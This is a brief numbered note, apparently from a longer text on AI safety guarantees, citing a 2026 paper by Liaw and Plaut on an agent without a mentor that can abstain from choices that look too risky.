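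7. If nobody will be available to answer, none of these guarantees applies. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent without a mentor that can abstain when a choice looks too risky.
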